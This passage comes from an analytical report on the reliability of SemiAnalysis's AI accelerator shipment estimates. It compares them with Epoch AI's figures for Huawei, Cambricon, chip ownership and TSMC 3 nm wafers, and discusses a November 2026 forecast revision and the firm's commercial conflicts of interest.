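Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei, so it combines other analysts' estimates. For 2024, SemiAnalysis and the broker Bernstein both put shipments of the Ascend 910B at 450,000, and the Chinese outlet 36kr reported about 400,000. The Financial Times figure was much lower, at 200,000. Only SemiAnalysis had an estimate for the newer 910C, about 50,000, and Epoch AI adopted it.

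The estimates for 2025 are much further apart. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) adds a forecast from Mizuho Securities that covers the 910A, 910B and 910C together. The last column of the table below converts the other estimates into H100-equivalents at the rates implied by Epoch AI's totals, about 0.35 per 910B and 0.77 per 910C.

| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | Total | H100-equivalents |
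|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 550,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 390,000 |
| Mizuho | | | 700,000 | |
| Bloomberg | | 300,000 | | 230,000 (910C only) |
| US Commerce Department | | | 200,000 | 70,000–150,000 |

Epoch AI says it stays close to SemiAnalysis because SemiAnalysis knows more about semiconductors and published far more detail than the other sources, whose estimates were only numbers in news reports. These are sensible reasons to prefer SemiAnalysis, but they don't show that its number is right. Bernstein's total is 13% below SemiAnalysis's, but its mix of chips implies about 30% less computing power.

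The choice also affects the stated uncertainty. Epoch AI's 90% interval for 2025 runs from 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents, so Bernstein's estimate falls outside it. Epoch AI calls its intervals for Huawei's unit counts "relatively unprincipled" in the notes to *AI chip production* and asks readers not to take them too literally. That caution seems right, and a range that included the serious alternatives would need to be wider.

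Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department's figure might cover only chips made entirely within China, while SemiAnalysis's count includes Ascends built from the dies that Huawei got from TSMC. If so, both figures could be roughly correct.

SemiAnalysis's 2025 total of 805,000 Huawei chips comes from a partly paywalled newsletter article of September 2025. Whether the number also appears in the Accelerator Model isn't public. The article's figures spread quickly in the trade press. The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* repeated the total, and Notebookcheck repeated the figure of 653,000 for the 910C. Design & Reuse's *China's AI Chip Ambitions Limited by HBM Memory Supply, Notes Report* misreported 805,000 as Huawei's manufacturing capacity for the 910C alone and added that memory shortages would keep production below that. SemiAnalysis's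 figure was for both chips and already allowed for the memory shortage.

Epoch AI's estimate for Cambricon relies little on SemiAnalysis because Cambricon publishes its own production figures. Its annual report says that it made 127,673 chips in 2025, an increase of 409.84%, which implies about 25,000 in 2024. Epoch AI treats these as Siyuan 590s, Cambricon's main AI chip. SemiAnalysis's estimate that all of Cambricon's 2024 revenue came from the 590 supports this, but Epoch AI could have reached the same count without it.

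### Who owns the chips

SemiAnalysis plays only a small part in Epoch AI's AI Chip Owners dataset, even though the Accelerator Model has a customer module. Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half using estimates from Bloomberg and Omdia, and checks Microsoft's and Meta's shares against their capital spending.

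Bloomberg's analysts estimated each company's share of Nvidia's revenue, while Omdia estimated how many GPUs each company bought in 2024. To compare them, Epoch AI scaled Omdia's numbers so that the five buyers together made up 45% of Nvidia's revenue, a total it chose to fit Bloomberg's estimates. Microsoft's share is then 18% on Omdia's numbers and 19% on Bloomberg's. Omdia's numbers support Bloomberg's on how much larger Microsoft's share is than the others', but they can't be used to check the 45% total.

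SemiAnalysis supplies some background on Oracle and an estimate that hyperscalers pay 5–10% less for servers than smaller cloud companies do. Epoch AI uses the discount to work out how many more chips a hyperscaler gets for each dollar than the average buyer:

extra chips factor = (1 − hyperscalers' market share × discount) ÷ (1 − discount)

If hyperscalers make up half the market and get a 10% discount, the factor is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06; with a 5% discount, it is 1.03. Even if SemiAnalysis were completely wrong about the discount, the hyperscalers' chip counts would change by only a few per cent. By comparison, Epoch AI's own mistake of counting Oracle's Nvidia chips twice inflated the total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%, according to its *Changelog* (2026) for the ownership data.

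Epoch AI uses different evidence for other owners. Its estimate for CoreWeave starts with the company's filing, which reported 250,000 GPUs at the end of 2024. Its estimate for Anthropic starts with Tan's statement that Broadcom would supply 1 gigawatt of TPUs in 2026, which is about 600,000 chips, or 10–20% of that year's production. SemiAnalysis's figure of more than 20% is a little higher, but it covers a later period.

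### Why agreement can mislead

When two estimates share an input, they also share its errors. Suppose two analysts estimate how many chips a company sold. The company actually sold 1 million at an average price of $30,000, earning $30 billion. Both analysts take a price of $24,000 from the same report. One divides the full $30 billion by that price and gets 1.25 million. The other first subtracts 2% for software and gets 1.225 million. Both estimates are more than 20% too high, but they differ by only 2%. That difference comes from how the analysts treat software, so comparing the estimates would not reveal the error in the price.

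For Huawei, SemiAnalysis's 653,000, Epoch AI's 600,000 and the figures reported in the trade press all derive from one estimate, so their agreement doesn't corroborate it. Epoch AI's separate model of chip components can't confirm its sales figures either, because the model uses those figures as inputs.

News coverage can also preserve an error that the source later corrects. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a total that Epoch AI had published on 8 January 2026, when it still estimated that there were 2.5 million Trainium2s. Epoch AI later removed 1.1 million of those chips, which had accounted for about 740,000 H100-equivalents, or 5% of the total.

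Readers often can't tell whether two estimates share inputs. For example, TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips* cites a research note in which the broker Fubon estimates Nvidia's 2026 supply at 8.2 million data-centre GPUs. The article doesn't connect the number to SemiAnalysis, but analysts who follow the same supply chain may well speak to the same suppliers. If they did, Fubon's agreement with another firm would be weaker evidence. Amazon's count of Trainium2 is much stronger evidence because Amazon knows how many chips it has without relying on analysts.

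## How far can outsiders check the figures, and what are the criticisms?

Non-subscribers can check very little of the Accelerator Model because SemiAnalysis publishes few of its figures and usually doesn't show how it calculated them. Epoch AI had this problem with SemiAnalysis's 2023 estimate of $24,000 per H100. It found no other report of anyone paying that little at the time, and couldn't tell whether Nvidia offered the price to customers who weren't buying a complete eight-GPU server board. The estimate is close to the average price implied by Huang's later disclosure, but that average covers about three years, and prices may have been higher during the 2023 shortage.

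Outsiders can sometimes check whether two published figures are consistent. For example, SemiAnalysis gave the H100 and the H200 the same price in 2024, although the H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM and the H100 has 80. Epoch AI estimates that the extra memory adds about $1,000 to the production cost, or about $4,000 to the price if Nvidia earns its usual margin of around 75%. It suspects that SemiAnalysis rounded. The difference matters when estimating chip counts from revenue, because the same revenue represents 14% fewer GPUs at $28,000 each than at $24,000.

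### What a subscription does and doesn't settle

Non-subscribers lack the unit counts for each chip and buyer, the evidence behind them, any range of error, and the earlier releases that would show how accurate past forecasts were. Subscribers get the unit counts, along with wafer counts, dies per wafer and yields, so they can redo the multiplication and check whether a quarter's packaging wafers were enough for the chips that supposedly shipped. This calculation does not show whether the wafer count itself is right. If the count came from a conversation with a supplier, subscribers have to trust SemiAnalysis's judgement of that supplier.

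Subscribers are also better placed to judge past forecasts. SemiAnalysis gives them an archive of the notes and webinars from each release, though it doesn't say whether the archive includes old workbooks. A client who has saved every workbook could compare the 2024 forecast for 2025 with the latest figure for 2025, but this would test the forecast only against SemiAnalysis's own later estimate. The product page mentions no record of accuracy against figures that chipmakers later disclosed.

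Epoch AI, by contrast, publishes the code and input sheets for its Nvidia estimates, so a reader who doubts a price can change it and rerun the model. The inputs can still be wrong. Epoch's original Trainium2 estimate was 79% higher than the number Amazon later announced. But readers could see that it relied on a guess about what share of the total was at two campuses, and could discount it accordingly, which they can't do with an unexplained SemiAnalysis figure.

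SemiAnalysis has good reason to keep its sources secret. An employee at a packaging company who discusses a customer's orders could lose their job if an analyst named them, and a specific enough figure might identify them even without a name. Protecting sources is a weaker reason for withholding error ranges and old forecasts, which SemiAnalysis could publish without exposing anyone. The more obvious reason is commercial, since clients pay for figures that other people don't have.

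The firm can also point to its size, with 85 employees in 11 countries according to Longport, and to its model's coverage of many chips and buyers for which no free estimate exists. Patel's own defence is that "every major company in the world pays for our data and reports." Longport says internal teams at Nvidia and other companies use the firm's research. Nvidia could check the model against its own H100 sales records, and a cloud company could check it against its purchases. If the numbers were wildly wrong, some of these clients would presumably stop paying.

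That is evidence, but it's hard to know how much. A cloud company can check the figures for its own purchases but not for its competitors', which are probably what it is paying to learn about. Clients also have no reason to publish what they find. An investor might keep buying a mediocre forecast because other investors trade on it.

### The smuggling figure

SemiAnalysis sometimes bases politically important claims on data that the public can't see. *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026), an article about Huang's brief departure from Nvidia, cited the Accelerator Model for the claim that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. The figure excludes chips that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. The article said that the model "tracks every AI chip's production and destination", which is a strong claim for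 a set of estimates.

The number of chips that 1.5 gigawatts represents depends on how much power each chip uses, including its share of the power for the server and cooling. At 1 kilowatt per chip, it is 1.5 million chips, and at 2 kilowatts, it is 750,000.

The evidence that the GPUs went to China is harder to reconstruct than the number. A smuggled GPU is normally first sold to a buyer in another country, and TSMC's wafer orders and Nvidia's revenue would look the same whether or not that buyer then sent it to China. SemiAnalysis must therefore rely on evidence from further down the supply chain. Its product page mentions some, including which manufacturers build racks for which customers, but doesn't explain how the firm would trace a server that the first buyer passed on. Nanos and colleagues promised in December to go through some of the data in more detail in an article for paying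 newsletter readers. That would make this claim easier to examine than most of the model, since anyone can buy a newsletter subscription.

### One direct numerical check

The best public comparison is Epoch AI's, which sets its own count of TSMC's 3 nm wafers against SemiAnalysis's estimates of the same shipments. Epoch AI bases its count on revenue and assumes a price of $20,000 per wafer. The last column below gives the average wafer price at which SemiAnalysis's count would match TSMC's revenue exactly.

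| Quarter of 2025 | SemiAnalysis | Epoch AI | Epoch AI higher by | Price that would fit SemiAnalysis's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 215,000 | 244,000 | 13% | $22,700 |
| Second | 285,000 | 302,000 | 6% | $21,200 |
| Third | 300,000 | 332,000 | 11% | $22,100 |
| Fourth | 385,000 | 400,000 | 4% | $20,800 |
| Year | 1,185,000 | 1,278,000 | 8% | $21,600 |

Epoch AI calls the two sets broadly consistent and suggests that its fixed price may explain the gap. TSMC charges customers different amounts and sells several versions of the 3 nm process, so the average price probably changes from quarter to quarter. The prices in the last column are plausible for the year as a whole, but two are slightly above Epoch AI's 90% range of $17,000 to $22,000, and the average would have had to fall, rise and fall again within a year. A changing mix of customers could explain those swings, or one of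 the two estimates could put some wafers in the wrong quarter.

The SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI estimates agree within 8% over a year, which is encouraging, but the two methods may overlap. Both groups have access to TSMC's revenue reports. If SemiAnalysis used them to estimate wafers, the comparison mostly tests whether the two groups assume similar prices.

The check also provides almost no information about the accelerators that most people want to count. Nvidia made its Hopper and Blackwell GPUs on TSMC's 5 nm family of processes, so the 3 nm wafers include no H100s or B200s. Many of those wafers went into phones. For accelerators that do use 3 nm, the total doesn't show how TSMC divided the wafers among customers. If SemiAnalysis correctly estimated that TSMC shipped 300,000 wafers in the third quarter, but credited Google with 45,000 when it got 30,000, the implied number of TPUs would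 be 50% too high even though the wafer totals matched.

The comparison supports the foundry part of the model. The disclosures from Nvidia and Amazon are better tests of chip counts, but outsiders can't compare them with the paid dataset's figures for the same chips. There is no comparable public test of the customer module.

### The November 2026 forecast revision

Forecasts need a separate assessment, because a firm can count last year's chips well and still misjudge demand in 2029. The revision that 456X Semi-AI dated to 13 November 2026 shows how much the forecasts can change in a short time. In the table, the old figures for 2027 to 2029 are calculated from the new figures and the reported percentage cuts.

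| Year | Old spending forecast | New spending forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | About the same | $392 billion | Almost none |
| 2027 | About $770 billion | $627 billion | −19% |
| 2028 | About $1.05 trillion | $758 billion | −28% |
| 2029 | About $1.35 trillion | $796 billion | −41% |
| 2030 | $1.53 trillion | $923 billion | −40% |

According to 456X Semi-AI, SemiAnalysis gave two main reasons. The leading AI companies had added less recurring revenue than expected in the third quarter, so they could afford less computing power, and lenders and shareholders had become warier of financing data centres. A smaller reason was the outcome of the US midterm elections, which delayed 5.8 gigawatts of data-centre capacity due in late 2027 and early 2028.

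The timing is a little odd, because SemiAnalysis had published its previous forecast only 11 days earlier, on 2 November, the day before the elections. The vote was new information, but SemiAnalysis considered it the least important of the three reasons. The third quarter had ended a month before the previous release, and investors don't usually lose confidence in 11 days. Perhaps the revenue figures arrived late, or the firm changed its mind about evidence it already had. Either way, anyone who quoted the 2 November forecast for 2029 was using a number that SemiAnalysis soon cut by two-fifths.

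Most of the evidence suggests that this was the firm's main forecast rather than a pessimistic scenario. 456X Semi-AI describes an updated model that replaced the previous one. EconoTimes presents the numbers as what SemiAnalysis now expects, and Eastmoney's *SemiAnalysis大幅下修AI算力预测* (2026), a story from the Chinese newswire Cailian Press, calls the revision the latest model update. The only contrary sign is a heading in the 456X Semi-AI post that refers to a "Downside Scenario", which may be the blogger's own wording. All three accounts are second-hand and could derive from the same client note, so their agreement is weak evidence. A subscriber could settle the question by checking the release.

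Secondary reports also get details wrong. Eastmoney's *SemiAnalysis重磅报告来袭！美国芯片或会过剩 已看到价格降温迹象* (2026) reported that demand for Nvidia's chips might fall by 66%. EconoTimes gives 66% as the cut to the forecast of Nvidia's computing revenue in 2030. These claims are very different, because revenue can be 66% below an old forecast and still be higher than it is today. The Eastmoney article also says that chip shipments would drop by 17% between 2026 and 2030, whereas 456X Semi-AI gives 17% as the reduction in total silicon area over those five years compared with the old forecast. A reader could easily mistake that cumulative figure for a cut that begins in 2026.

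Spending forecasts are a poor guide to chip numbers because price assumptions change. SemiAnalysis left its forecast of Broadcom's shipments for 2026 to 2030 unchanged but cut its forecast of the company's custom-chip revenue by 11%, because cheaper HBM would lower the selling price. It also reduced the assumed price of Feynman, a future Nvidia GPU, from about $110,000 to $98,000, and that of the chip's successor from about $191,000 to $118,000. After the revision, it still expects total silicon area to grow by 80% in 2028 and 57% in 2029, but expects spending to grow by only 5% in 2029.

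### From shortage to possible surplus

In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues warned of a shortage of TSMC's 3 nm wafers, but by late November SemiAnalysis was warning of a possible glut. Eastmoney reports that the firm had seen chip prices begin to cool, starting with Nvidia's, and that it expected a new US export ban to leave more chips for American buyers just as Google and Amazon increased the supply of their own.

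The November forecast cuts are mostly not a reversal of the March article, which was about how many chips TSMC could make in 2026 and 2027. The cuts are largest from 2028 onwards, and they stem from how many chips customers can pay for and power. The surplus would also be an American one, created partly by keeping chips out of other countries. TSMC could still be short of wafers while a data-centre operator in Texas has a choice of suppliers.

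The two positions conflict somewhat over 2027. SemiAnalysis cut its spending forecast for that year by 19%, and according to EconoTimes it also cut the expected power draw of Nvidia's accelerators by 14%, which suggests it now expects fewer chips, not just cheaper ones. If so, AI might need less than the 86% of TSMC's 3 nm capacity that Chiam and colleagues expected, so it is worth checking whether SemiAnalysis has changed that figure before using it.

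Outsiders can check the forecast more easily while manufacturing limits shipments, because they can compare at least some of the wafer, packaging and memory estimates that constrain it with public figures. If customers' budgets become the limit, those estimates only show how many chips companies could have made. The forecast then depends on SemiAnalysis's view of demand, which is the half of its method that it explains least.

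### Commercial interests

SemiAnalysis sells research to companies whose chips it counts and to investors who can trade on the results. Longport, drawing on reporting by The Information, says Patel owns shares in about 20 startups. They include Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, and Enfabrica, a chip startup that made a licensing and hiring deal with Nvidia worth more than $900 million.

The firm's data also affects which shares some investment funds hold. *The fastest revenue ramp in tech history*, published by WisdomTree, lists the Accelerator Model among the SemiAnalysis models that inform the index behind WisdomTree's AI infrastructure exchange-traded fund (ETF). SemiAnalysis helped design the index and also has a research partnership with another fund company, Tema ETFs. A wrong shipment estimate could therefore influence how funds invest the savings of people who have never heard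 of SemiAnalysis.

SemiAnalysis' *Compliance Polices* requires employees to get approval for every personal trade. It also restricts trading in hundreds of semiconductor and AI securities, along with any others that feature prominently in recent or forthcoming articles. An outside company helps run the compliance programme, and staff receive annual training on topics such as handling confidential information that could move a share price. The firm issues no share ratings or price targets. A second version, SemiAnalysis' *Compliance Policies*, has nearly the same rules but doesn't mention approval for every trade.

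These rules are stricter than might be expected of a newsletter company, but they have gaps. SemiAnalysis says its research practices meet the standards of FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, but it isn't a member, so FINRA doesn't supervise it. The published rules don't cover how the firm handles private startup stakes like Patel's. A qualified supervisory analyst reviews research for institutional investors before publication, but not the newsletter, where most outsiders get their SemiAnalysis figures.

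A lawsuit has drawn attention to how the firm handles information. According to Longport, Patel dismissed an employee, Wei Zhou, in early 2026, and the two then sued each other. Zhou alleges that Patel asked him to put internal information about the cloud company Fluidstack into research reports, after Patel had set up a vehicle to raise money for Fluidstack, and fired him for refusing. Patel's counterclaim says he fired Zhou for misconduct, including rudeness to colleagues. Both declined to comment. Several clients called SemiAnalysis to ask what it does with their information, and the firm plans to commission an outside report to reassure them. Their concern matters here because the dataset may depend on companies talking freely, though the dispute itself isn't about accelerator counts.

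Patel has answered doubts about his independence by pointing out that SemiAnalysis gave Prime Intellect, a cloud company he has invested in, only a Bronze in its ranking of cloud providers. Fluidstack got a Gold. He also told The Information that he published a pessimistic note about Nvidia's Rubin chips several days after Huang praised SemiAnalysis on stage. The November revision also made larger cuts to the figures for Nvidia than to those for any other supplier. These examples make simple favouritism towards Nvidia less likely, but they don't show that the figures are right.

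It is also hard to say whether commercial pressure would push a chip count up or down. Nvidia might prefer a high forecast of its own sales and a rival might prefer a low one, while a hedge fund wants the correct number before anyone else has it. The evidence about Patel's investments and clients does not show that SemiAnalysis has altered a shipment estimate to suit any of them, but an outsider who suspected this would have no good way to check.
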